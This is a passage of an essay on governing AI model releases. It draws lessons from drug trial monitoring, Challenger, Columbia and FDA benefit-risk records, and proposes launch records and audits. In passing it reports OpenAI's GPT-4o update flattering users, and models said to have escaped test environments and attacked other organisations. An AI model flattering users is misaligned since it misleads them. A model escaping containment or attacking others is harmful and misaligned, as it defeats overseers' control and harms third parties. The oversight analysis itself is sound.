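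The committee keeps separate minutes of its closed sessions, which the company does not see until the trial is over. The FDA can then request them, so a regulator who doubts a decision can read what the members knew when they made it. The members deliberate knowing that the FDA may later read these minutes.

Formally, a data monitoring committee only advises the company, which decides whether to stop a trial. But the company can't easily ignore that advice. The FDA expects to be told about recommendations to change a trial for safety reasons, and a company that carried on after its committee advised stopping would have to defend that decision to regulators, to hospital ethics boards and perhaps in court. OpenAI's testers also gave advice, but nobody outside the company was going to ask what it was.

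An AI company could copy much of this. A committee could review the testers' verdicts and the A/B results in a closed session, without the product team, and seal its minutes until some months after the release. It would have less guidance than a trial committee, because nobody can calculate an O'Brien–Fleming stopping boundary for a model that seems slightly off. The count of "not ready" verdicts could serve as a similar guide, and the committee could depart from it if it recorded why.

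### The VIGOR trial

The company that wants the drug approved usually appoints and pays the committee. In VIGOR, a trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx, the committee had even closer ties to the company. Merck enrolled about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis in 1999 to test whether Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems than naproxen, an older drug.

National Public Radio reconstructed the safety board's deliberations from documents released in lawsuits. In November 1999 the board learned that 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. If the two drugs were equally risky, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials. The minutes called the trends "disconcerting" but noted that the numbers were small, and the board let the trial continue. In December the risk on Vioxx was still about twice that on naproxen.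 The board again voted to continue, and asked Merck for a plan to analyse the heart problems.

In February 2000, the board's chairman disclosed that he and his wife owned about $73,000 of Merck shares. He also took on paid consulting work for the company. The statistician who prepared the board's figures was a Merck employee.

There were respectable reasons to continue the trial. It had no placebo group, so naproxen might have been protecting the heart rather than Vioxx harming it, and Vioxx turned out to halve serious stomach problems. Stopping early would also have left weaker evidence about heart attacks. By the end, 20 patients on Vioxx had had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. Merck kept selling the drug until September 2004, when the outside board monitoring a different, placebo-controlled trial recommended stopping that trial because of heart attacks and strokes.

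Nobody can show that the shares influenced the chairman, but an outsider who reads the minutes cannot rule out that influence as an explanation for the board's patience. Financial ties therefore make the record less reliable as evidence, even when the members are honest. For an AI company, the same would apply to a reviewer with stock options or a committee member whose own business depends on the company.

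### Challenger and the burden of proof

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was for freezing weather, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would stiffen and let hot gas escape. They recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53°F, their temperature on the coldest previous launch.

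NASA managers on the call attacked the evidence, which was mixed because seals had also been damaged on warm days. Thiokol asked for a few minutes to confer in private. One of its senior executives told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat", and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation without the engineers' agreement. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts.

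Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that the engineers had been expected "to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. In an ordinary preflight review, he said, contractors instead had to show that their equipment was ready.

The reversal mattered because the evidence, as the engineers presented it, proved neither side's case. The launch would have waited if Thiokol had needed to show that the seals would work in the cold, but it went ahead because the engineers had to show that the seals would fail. Better charts might have settled the matter. The engineers, who had one evening to make their case, had looked mainly at flights with damaged seals. When the commission added the flights with undamaged seals, it found a clear pattern. Seals had been damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, and on all four colder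 flights.

The Thiokol engineers' objections also never reached the NASA officials who gave the final approval. The commission recommended changes to prevent this, but after the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, investigators found that the burden of proof had again shifted to the engineers. Foam from the fuel tank had struck Columbia's wing during launch, and engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit. Managers asked them to show a need for the pictures, which was difficult without first seeing the damage.

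OpenAI put its testers in much the same position over HH. They had to justify delaying the launch, which would otherwise go ahead without further justification. A tester who finds a model slightly off can rarely prove that it is harmful. The company can look through training data, compare versions and run new tests, so it makes sense to require the company to do the explaining.

Under the rewritten promise, the reviewer has to resolve only the concern that the testers raised, because nobody can prove that a chatbot is safe in every conversation. A company that had to prove this would never release anything.

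### What NASA changed after Columbia

The Columbia investigators recommended an engineering authority with its own funding, no responsibility for schedules or costs, and control over any waiver of technical requirements. NASA responded by creating technical authorities for engineering and safety, and later for health. The staff of these authorities work alongside each programme but report through a separate chain of command, so a programme manager who is behind schedule does not control their budgets.

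NASA also created a formal dissent process. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, record the disagreement but support the decision, or ask for a higher-level review. In a review, the two sides try to agree on the facts and describe their positions in a joint memo. The dispute then goes up both lines of management, as far as NASA's administrator if necessary. Managers can still override an objection, but they have to say that they are doing so.

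STS-121, the second shuttle flight after Columbia, was an early test of NASA's new approach. On the previous flight, in July 2005, a large piece of foam had again come off the tank. NASA removed the section of foam responsible but left the smaller foam ramps over some brackets, although the ramps could also shed pieces. At the flight readiness review in June 2006, Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, recorded "no-go" because they wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first.

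Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled Scolese and O'Connor and publicly explained why. If foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could find the damage in orbit and shelter on the International Space Station until a rescue flight arrived, so he was risking the vehicle more than their lives. He also argued that a delay would force NASA to rush later flights, because the shuttle was due to retire in 2010 and the station was unfinished. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal. They said that NASA was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open" and agreed that the crew could get home safely.

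Griffin was hardly neutral, since he was responsible for the schedule he cited. But he cited it openly, so critics could argue that a deadline was a poor reason. Before STS-121 launched, reporters knew who had objected, why, and what answer they had been given, whereas it took a presidential commission to establish who had objected to the Challenger launch.

AI companies can make an argument like Griffin's about the crew, because they can withdraw a model after release. But the argument works only if the company would notice the fault quickly and users would come to no lasting harm before the model was withdrawn. Someone who has stopped taking medication on a chatbot's advice could be seriously harmed before engineers restore the old version.

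### Why a safe flight does not settle the matter

STS-121 launched on 4 July 2006 and landed safely, but that is very weak evidence that Griffin was right. Suppose that before the launch someone thought Griffin's view and the objectors' view equally likely, and that the chance of losing the shuttle was one in 1,000 on Griffin's view and one in 50 on the objectors'. A safe flight was very likely on either view (99.9% or 98%), so seeing one should lower that person's confidence in the objectors' view only from 50% to 49.5%.

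Even a long run of successes can mislead. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If each flight had carried a one-in-50 risk of such a loss, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 62%. Some of those flights had damaged seals, and managers took their safe return as a sign that the damage was tolerable.

Reviewers can judge an override fairly only by what the decision-maker knew at the time, so a bad outcome does not prove that the override was careless. They could ask whether Griffin had understood the objection, whether the rescue plan was realistic, and whether he would have accepted the same argument if the schedule had been comfortable. They can answer these questions even when nothing goes wrong, but only if someone wrote down the objection and the reply before the launch.

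A chatbot's release provides more evidence than a single flight, because millions of conversations follow it. The company will soon find out if the model flatters one user in ten. But if the model slowly makes a few isolated people dependent on it, months may pass without a complaint, and a manager who overrode a tester's warning will seem to have been right.

### OpenAI's two oversight bodies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints its chair and appoints its members for one-year terms. Before a major release, the group reads internal reports on the model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI states in its Preparedness Framework that leaders can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The group also commits to keeping its recommendations as undisruptive as it can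 while still reducing the risk.

Some features give this advice a little more weight. OpenAI documents the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI draws on the group's advice to write a justification for accepting a model's remaining risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. A similar written justification would be useful for any override. But there is no publicly known case of the group stopping a launch, and its remit under the Preparedness Framework does not cover faults like HH's.

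The group also depends on other people's reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026 and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says its research leaders for each area report to its head of safety. Moving specialists closer to the engineers may help them notice problems sooner, but it may also leave nobody who sees all the concerns together when several small ones add up.

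The Safety and Security Committee has much more power on paper. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed on the committee's powers with California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state. The resulting *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the committee require measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

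The second phrase is important for soft criteria because it lets the committee stop a model on judgement alone, even if the model has passed every test that OpenAI has set. The memorandum also requires the directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' interests, when they decide on safety and security. OpenAI must give the committee "an effective approval right" by contract and tell the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee.

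It is unclear how far this covers ordinary behaviour. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed much of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has never explained what it counts as a safety and security issue and has not published the contract. A chatbot that encourages delusions ought to count as a safety issue, but one that flatters people might not, and OpenAI could treat a tester's vague unease as a matter for the product team.

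The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever information that board receives. But testers' complaints may never reach the board. Managers apparently settled the argument over HH among themselves, and if so, a chair with full rights to the board's papers would have found nothing about it in them. The committee can demand reports from OpenAI's leaders, but it has to know what to ask for.

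Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had resisted. This is better evidence than a clause in an agreement because it shows that the committee can slow a launch and that the company complies. But OpenAI has not published which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ever acted on a qualitative concern or missed cases that deserved a delay.

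Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that they have their own staff. It also could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier security failures that led to the attack on Hugging Face. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The memorandum divides the work differently.

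Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit had to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board within a year. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by campaigners who think OpenAI has put profit first, says the appointment of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026 brought the number to two out of 11. Two other directors, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. After VIGOR, it is easy to see why critics object to such ties, though the ties do not show that anyone has judged a model too leniently.

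### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works mainly by electing four of the company's seven directors. Its trustees also choose their own successors, which makes it hard for executives or investors to replace a troublesome trustee with a friendlier one. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors, and they hold no shares in the company. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported another appointment in October.

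Choosing directors is a slow way to stop a launch. The trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them, and the board would then have to overrule the chief executive. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant in early October 2026, which left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties. Until the Trust filled the seat, its directors could not outvote the others over a release.

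Version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from April 2026, gave the Trust some direct influence. Anthropic now has to brief the trustees regularly, and they can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. This gives them a way to check what management tells them. But the trustees would probably learn little from these reports about a model whose only warning sign was that its manner troubled its testers.

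The trust agreement is not public, so it is hard to tell whether the trustees can block a release themselves. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) ("Who really has a say at Anthropic before it goes public"), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the Trust as opaque but able to stop company decisions. The Trust is not publicly known to have stopped a launch. It may never have needed to, or it may have exerted its influence privately.

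### Who would decide under the rewritten promise

The main weakness of the rewritten promise is that OpenAI could appoint a lenient reviewer. The Safety and Security Committee could appoint the reviewer instead, and testers could send their verdicts directly to the committee so that managers could not soften them.

If the reviewer wanted to clear a model and any tester who had objected still disagreed, both sides would write down their positions, as at NASA, and the committee would rule before the launch. The chief executive's one exception, for models already harming users, would remain. The committee would record its reasons when it ruled and keep its minutes sealed for a fixed period, perhaps six months.

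This would not overwhelm part-time directors. Under the three-zone rule, a good model has about a 9% chance of drawing enough objections to be held. If OpenAI prepared twenty good updates in a year, about two would go to the reviewer, and the committee would hear only those that the reviewer and the testers could not settle. Bad models would add cases, but the committee exists to handle them.

Getting the committee to meet quickly would be a greater difficulty. If it took three weeks to convene, a short investigation would become a long delay, and managers would soon press for exceptions. OpenAI would need at least two or three members who could meet within a couple of days, with a technical adviser who did not report to the product team. It would also have to decide what happens if the members cannot agree, and the promise would mean nothing unless the release stayed on hold in that case.

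## How drug regulators record the reasons for a judgement

Outsiders can judge an override more fairly if the person who made it had to write down the objection and the answer to it. Drug regulators routinely keep such records. Every drug can cause harm, so the FDA, the American regulator, approves a drug as safe if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks for the patients who will take it. The agency has no formula for comparing the two. *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), the FDA's guidance for drug companies, calls the comparison an "informed judgment" and explains how the agency's reviewers set out their reasons.

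In 2012 Congress told the FDA to adopt a structured framework for its benefit-risk judgements but left the legal standard for approval unchanged. The agency's web page on this work, *Enhancing Benefit-Risk Assessment in Regulatory Decision-Making*, lists the goals as clarity, transparency and consistency.

### The FDA's framework and the European effects table

FDA reviewers fill in a table with five rows.

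| Row | What reviewers consider |
|---|---|
| **Analysis of condition** | How severe the disease is, whom it affects, and which symptoms matter most to patients |
| **Current treatment options** | How well existing treatments work, what side effects they have, and which patients they fail |
| **Benefit** | How large and lasting the effect is, how sound the trials were, and whether they measured something patients care about |
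| **Risk and risk management** | How severe, common and reversible the harms are, whether the drug causes them, and whether warnings or restrictions would help |
| **Conclusions regarding benefit-risk** | How the benefits compare with the risks, given the disease, the alternatives and the remaining uncertainty |

The first four rows have two columns. Under "Evidence and Uncertainties", reviewers write what the studies found and what remains unknown. Under "Conclusions and Reasons", they write what they conclude from this and why. Suppose three of the 1,000 patients in a six-month trial of a painkiller developed liver damage. The reviewers would put those figures in the left-hand column and note that nobody has studied longer use. In the right-hand column, they might conclude that the risk is serious but that monthly blood tests would detect most cases in time. A reader who accepts the figures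 can still dispute the conclusion, and can see where the disagreement begins.

The rows on the disease and its treatments come first because they affect how much risk is tolerable. The FDA may accept a dangerous side effect in a drug for a fatal disease that has no other treatment, but refuse the same side effect in a medicine that healthy people take as a precaution.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the FDA's counterpart in the European Union, also uses a more compact summary called an effects table. Each row covers one important benefit or harm. The columns give a short description, the unit of measurement, the results with the drug and with the comparison treatment, the strength of the evidence and the references. EMA tried the table on nine products between January and May 2013 and later made it standard practice.

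Slides from the EMA show how assessors can make mistakes when recording the reasons for a judgement. In a table from an arthritis example, one row showed that 28.9% of patients on the drug had a sustained remission, compared with 15.0% in the other group. The next row gave the share of patients with sustained low disease activity, which was 43.8% on the drug. Everyone in remission also has low disease activity, so the assessors had counted part of the benefit twice. Other assessors had included too much information, or effects that had not influenced the decision.

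An effects table works well for numbers but leaves little room for reasons, so European assessors place it inside a longer report. That report has separate headings for the importance of each effect, the trade-offs between benefits and risks, and the conclusions, according to a presentation by the EMA's Andreas Kouroumalis.

### Why neither agency relies on a score

The agencies could also have calculated a total. In multi-criteria decision analysis, assessors score a drug on each benefit and harm, weight the scores, and add them up. Suppose that, out of every 100 patients, a new drug relieves the symptoms of 20 more than the old drug does but causes one more serious bleed. The new drug scores +10 if a bleed counts as much as the relief of 10 patients, but −10 if it counts as much as the relief of 30.

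The FDA objected in a 2013 plan for the framework that such weights would be debatable at best and arbitrary at worst, and that a final score would hide them from readers who wanted to understand the decision. An EMA working group likewise recommended "a structured and mainly qualitative approach". The EMA later worked through five quantitative models but considered its framework useful with or without one.

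Advocates of scoring reply that the weights exist even if nobody writes them down. An agency that approves the drug in the example has decided that a serious bleed is less bad than leaving 20 patients in discomfort. If it had to state that figure, patients could object to it, other assessors could try different weights, and anyone could check whether the agency had treated the last drug the same way. With a purely verbal explanation, an agency can weigh bleeding heavily in one case and lightly in the next without anybody noticing.

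That argument is good when people can count the effects. It is much weaker for a launch like GPT-4o's, because nobody can say how many satisfied users make up for one uneasy tester. A company could still ask its executives a similar question, such as how many users a model would have to harm before they would regret launching it. Their answers would at least expose disagreements among them.

### What outsiders can see

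FDA rules require the agency's file on a decision to show any significant disagreement among its staff and how the agency resolved it. Employees who worked on the matter can add a memo giving their own view. When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must publish the main documents within 30 days, including a summary review that covers disagreements within the team. For some difficult applications, the FDA consults an advisory committee of outside experts, who normally discuss the evidence and vote in public.

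Staff at an AI company usually have no such file. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the company's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. Executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The public learned of the emails only because reporters found out about them. If the employees had been able to file a memo that the company had to keep and answer, an auditor would have known where to find their warning.

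### How often the FDA departs from its advisers

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug advisory committees from 2010 to 2021 in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. In the 298 cases where they could compare the vote with the FDA's eventual action, the two matched 262 times (88%). *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, which covers 88 meetings, reports 85% agreement.

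The direction of the disagreements depends on how long after the committee's vote one looks. The table shows what happened to new drugs after a committee voted on them.

| Committee's vote | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The later figures exclude eight votes that a committee replaced with a new one. By November 2022, 20 of the 25 disagreements about new drugs were approvals after a negative vote. This makes the FDA look more lenient than its advisers, but half of the approvals that followed a negative vote came at least 700 days after it, when the company may have had better evidence. Within the first year, the FDA was about as likely to hold back a drug its advisers had voted for as to approve one they had voted against. An earlier study of votes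 from 2008 to 2015 also looked at the first year and found disagreement in 22% of cases, with the FDA more often the stricter side.

High agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees does not prove that the agency listens to them. As Daval and colleagues point out, committees may predict what the agency would have done anyway, or the agency may choose members who are likely to agree with it. The FDA also decides when to consult a committee. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and the agency rarely reconvened a committee before approving a drug that the committee had voted against.

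The review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* concludes that the FDA avoids reconvening committees to protect its reputation. The voting data cannot establish that motive, since the agency could also be avoiding meetings because they are slow and expensive. The FDA publishes the votes, so anyone who doubts the agency can count them, but nobody can do the same for the recommendations of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

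### Aducanumab

The most notorious disagreement was over Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials early because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Its later analysis of the complete data found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit. About four in ten patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, usually without symptoms.

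In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the successful trial could count as the primary evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA still approved the drug in June 2021, on grounds it had not asked the committee to vote on. Aducanumab clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency decided that this was reasonably likely to help patients.

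Three committee members resigned within days. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, and readers may want to bear that in mind when considering its criticism of the FDA's use of committees. The FDA then published its reviews, so outsiders could see that its statisticians had opposed approval while senior officials had supported it, and could read both sides' reasons.

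Two committees of the House of Representatives investigated for 18 months and reported in December 2022 that the approval process had been "rife with irregularities". FDA staff and Biogen had worked on a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. The agency had reviewed the drug for nine months under its usual standard and then switched to the amyloid argument within about three weeks. Its internal review counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges with Biogen in a year, but staff had not kept proper records of all their contacts.

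The FDA's records showed who had disagreed and that the grounds for approval had changed, but they did not stop the agency from making a decision that its advisers rejected. The public reviews were much less helpful on the FDA's relationship with Biogen, because so much of it was informal. It took a congressional investigation with access to internal documents to fill that gap. Similarly, an AI company could keep a careful launch file that left out the conversation in which the product team persuaded the reviewer.

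Aducanumab sold badly. In April 2022 Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, limited coverage of the drug mainly to patients in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling it, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or effectiveness. Lecanemab, a later drug that also clears amyloid, modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial, so the FDA's theory was more plausible than some critics allowed, even though aducanumab failed commercially. Because the FDA had published its reasoning, people could test it against the new evidence.

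### What drug companies leave out

For decades the FDA was much less open about drugs it refused than about those it approved. When it refuses a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter listing its reasons. Until recently it generally kept these letters confidential, so investors and patients had to rely on what the company chose to announce.

In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA published a study in the BMJ, a medical journal, of 61 refusal letters from August 2008 to June 2013. They checked whether each of the FDA's statements in a letter also appeared in the company's press release.

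- The letters contained 687 statements about the applications, and the press releases matched 93 of them, or 14%.
- In 11 of the 61 cases, the company issued no press release. In another 13, the release did not match anything in the letter.
- The FDA asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness in 32 letters, and 19 of the press releases mentioned it.
- Seven letters reported more deaths among patients taking the drug. One press release mentioned this.

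The 14% figure sounds worse than it is, because a letter may contain dozens of technical points and it would be unreasonable to expect a company to announce every labelling problem in a short press release. The result about deaths is harder to excuse, although it rests on only seven cases. The researchers worked for the agency whose letters they were defending, but few other people could read both documents.

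In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of these letters, mostly about drugs it had since approved. In September it added 89 about applications it had not approved, and promised to release new letters soon after sending them. It removes trade secrets and personal information from the letters before publishing them. Anyone can now compare a company's press release with the letter it received.

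AI companies that withhold a model are in the position drug companies were in before 2025. The public hears about the decision from the company, if at all, and cannot see the internal reasons. There is also no letter from a regulator giving the reasons, so the company writes both the reasons and the announcement. It may play down a fault that also affects models already in use, or exaggerate its caution when the real problem was cost. A company can leave out a lot even when it apologises, as OpenAI did when its first explanation of the GPT-4o episode did not mention the testers.

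The obvious remedy is to publish the redacted decision document alongside the announcement. An auditor could also use Lurie's method. If testers had raised 20 separate concerns about a model and the company's statement mentioned three, the match would be 15%, and the auditor could check whether the other 17 were trivial.

### A launch record for GPT-4o

A company could use the FDA's two columns to record its reasons for releasing or withholding a model on one page. The table below does this for HH, the GPT-4o update of April 2025. It relies on later disclosures by OpenAI and reporters about what the company knew at launch.

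| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose and alternative** | HH is meant to improve ChatGPT's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI could keep the March version, GG, in service. | OpenAI has not disclosed what it thought a delay would cost. |
| **Benefit** | Results on stored prompts are generally good. In A/B tests, users prefer HH's answers and are more likely to return daily. But OpenAI also used users' ratings in training, so the A/B tests are not fully independent evidence. | Users' response favours a launch. |
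| **Risk and risk management** | Staff have discussed sycophancy, but OpenAI has no pre-launch test for it. The Model Behavior team thinks HH is too eager to validate users. OpenAI can go back to GG if necessary. | OpenAI has not disclosed any assessment of this risk. |
| **Testers' verdicts** | Some expert testers say HH feels slightly off. OpenAI has not disclosed how many, or which conversations troubled them. | Users' response outweighs the testers' unease. |
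| **Dissent and reply** | By three employees' account, staff have set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. | OpenAI has not disclosed a reply. |
| **Decision** | OpenAI launches HH on 24 April 2025. | OpenAI has not disclosed who approved the launch or what would have made that person withdraw the model. |

OpenAI used users' approval twice, as the main benefit of HH and as its answer to the testers, much as the assessors in the arthritis example counted remission twice. That reason would have looked out of place in the risk row, because people often enjoy flattery, so their approval could not show that the model wasn't flattering them. Whoever filled in the row would have had to find another reason, order a test, or write that OpenAI was launching the model without knowing whether it flattered users.

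An executive could still have written "risk low" and launched the model, but that claim would have been on the page for a colleague to challenge before the launch and an auditor to examine afterwards. This only works if the company completes the record before it decides and adds later changes as dated notes, because anyone can write sensible reasons once they know how a launch turned out.

The record would also suit the rewritten promise, under which OpenAI publishes testers' concerns and the reviewer's reasons within 14 days of a release. OpenAI could publish the whole page at the same time. For a withheld model, it could publish the page when it announces the decision to withhold. It would have to remove anything that could help someone misuse a model, but few of the entries for HH would have needed to be redacted.

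### How a launch record differs from a safety case

AI companies have been moving towards a longer document, the safety case, in which a developer argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer starts with a claim, such as "this model cannot escape its test environment", divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to older industries where failures can kill people. British offshore oil operators, for example, have had to write safety cases since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

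Someone writing a safety case sets out to prove that something is safe, and so may overlook signs that it isn't. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had already assumed the aircraft was safe.

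On 28 September 2026 OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes AI training safety guidelines"), describes the procedure in more detail. The training team argues that its alignment training, containment of the model and monitoring are adequate. Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders review the case, and each can veto the run. OpenAI says it is putting these guidelines into practice.

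The dissent report is the best part of this procedure, and launch records should include one. It makes objecting somebody's job, so the company does not have to rely on an employee being brave enough to speak up. It might also have helped with the Nimrod safety case, which needed a reviewer who did not already believe its conclusion.

The two documents otherwise serve different purposes. OpenAI's guidelines cover training runs and the danger that a model will misbehave or escape, so they would not have applied to the launch of a flattering chatbot. A safety case is also poorly suited to recording a tester's unease, because its author has to argue for a specific claim, and nobody could support the claim that "nothing about this model is slightly off". A launch record can include a concern that nobody can explain yet.

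The guidelines also give the public less information than the FDA does. By 卜's account, auditors and internal bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee get access to the safety cases, while the public gets the findings of investigations into serious incidents. The public would therefore learn OpenAI's reasoning mainly when something had gone wrong. The FDA publishes its reviews of new drugs whether or not the drugs later cause problems, so people can see what a cautious or careless approval normally looks like.

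Dissent reports also depend on staff feeling free to write them. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the dismissals and the way OpenAI handled them left former colleagues afraid to speak up. This is one side of a dispute. A company could check whether fear is affecting its records by comparing each dissent report with the faults that users found after the launch. If the reports rarely contain a serious objection but users keep finding serious faults, the writers either cannot spot problems or have stopped writing down what they think.

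## Checking from outside whether the criterion was applied

A launch record helps outsiders only if they can check that it is complete. Suppose OpenAI adopted the rewritten promise and reported that one of ten testers had recorded "not ready" for a new model. Readers could not tell whether a second tester had also objected until a manager talked them out of it, or whether OpenAI had tested an earlier version, disliked the result and started again. To find out, an auditor would need to read the notes and messages behind the published figure and talk to the testers.

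By December 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. That is much more access than outsiders had a year earlier, but the evaluators mainly study how models behave and how well the companies monitor them. Neither company is known to have asked an evaluator to check why it released a particular model.

### An audit in seven steps

An auditor who wanted to know whether OpenAI had kept the rewritten promise for a year could do the following.

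1. The auditor obtains the criterion as it stood on the day of each launch, with proof of the date. A company that wants to keep some details private can publish a hash, a short code computed from a document that changes if anyone alters a single letter. The auditor later recomputes the code from the full text and compares the two.
2. The auditor lists every model that reached users and every version that OpenAI tested and then abandoned. OpenAI's own list is only a starting point. The auditor compares it with records that staff keep for other reasons, such as logs of which model answered users' messages and the register of A/B tests.
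3. For each model, the auditor follows every flag from the tester's original notes, through any summaries, to the decision. The wording may change on the way, so that "it keeps telling people they are right" becomes "minor issue with tone".
4. The auditor interviews testers in private, choosing whom to see and including some who have left the company. Each tester says whether they had a worry they did not record, and whether anyone asked them to reconsider a verdict.
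5. The auditor searches chat channels, bug reports and emails from the weeks before each launch for flags that never reached the record.
6. A separate panel tries some of the models again, without knowing what the first testers thought or which models OpenAI released.
7. The auditor publishes an opinion on whether OpenAI kept its promise, and describes what the audit could not establish.

Searching staff messages would have mattered most in April 2025, because the reported Slack channel about sycophancy does not seem to appear in the formal results for HH. An auditor who read only the launch file would have greatly underestimated the testers' warning. By searching for the model's internal name plus words such as "weird", "off" or "flattering", the auditor would probably have found the channel in an afternoon.

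Employees may write less candidly if they expect an auditor to read their messages. OpenAI could limit the search to a few weeks and to messages about the model, but some staff would still move awkward conversations to the phone. The interviews are a partial remedy, because someone afraid to write "we should not launch this" may tell an auditor so in private. The auditor may also find in the messages what an interviewee has forgotten or prefers not to say.

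An audit would also require OpenAI to keep the testers' notes, the relevant messages and a working copy of every version it tested, including the system prompt, for at least as long as the auditor might want them. If staff deleted the versions that testers disliked, nobody could test those versions again to check the testers' judgement.

### How many launches to check

Suppose a company has a very large number of launches, and in 5% of them somebody raised a flag that is missing from the file. If an auditor checks 30 launches at random, the chance that none has a missing flag is 0.95^30, or about 21%. The auditor therefore has about a 79% chance of finding at least one missing flag.

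That assumes the auditor always notices when a flag is missing, which is optimistic because the problem is that the flag is somewhere else. The last column of the table shows the results if the auditor notices only half the time.

| Launches checked | Chance of finding a missing flag if the auditor always notices | Chance if the auditor notices half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 30 | 79% | 53% |
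| 59 | 95% | 78% |

An audit that finds no missing flags is also weaker evidence than it seems. If nearly one launch in ten had a missing flag, an auditor who never overlooked one would still find none in 30 launches about 5% of the time.

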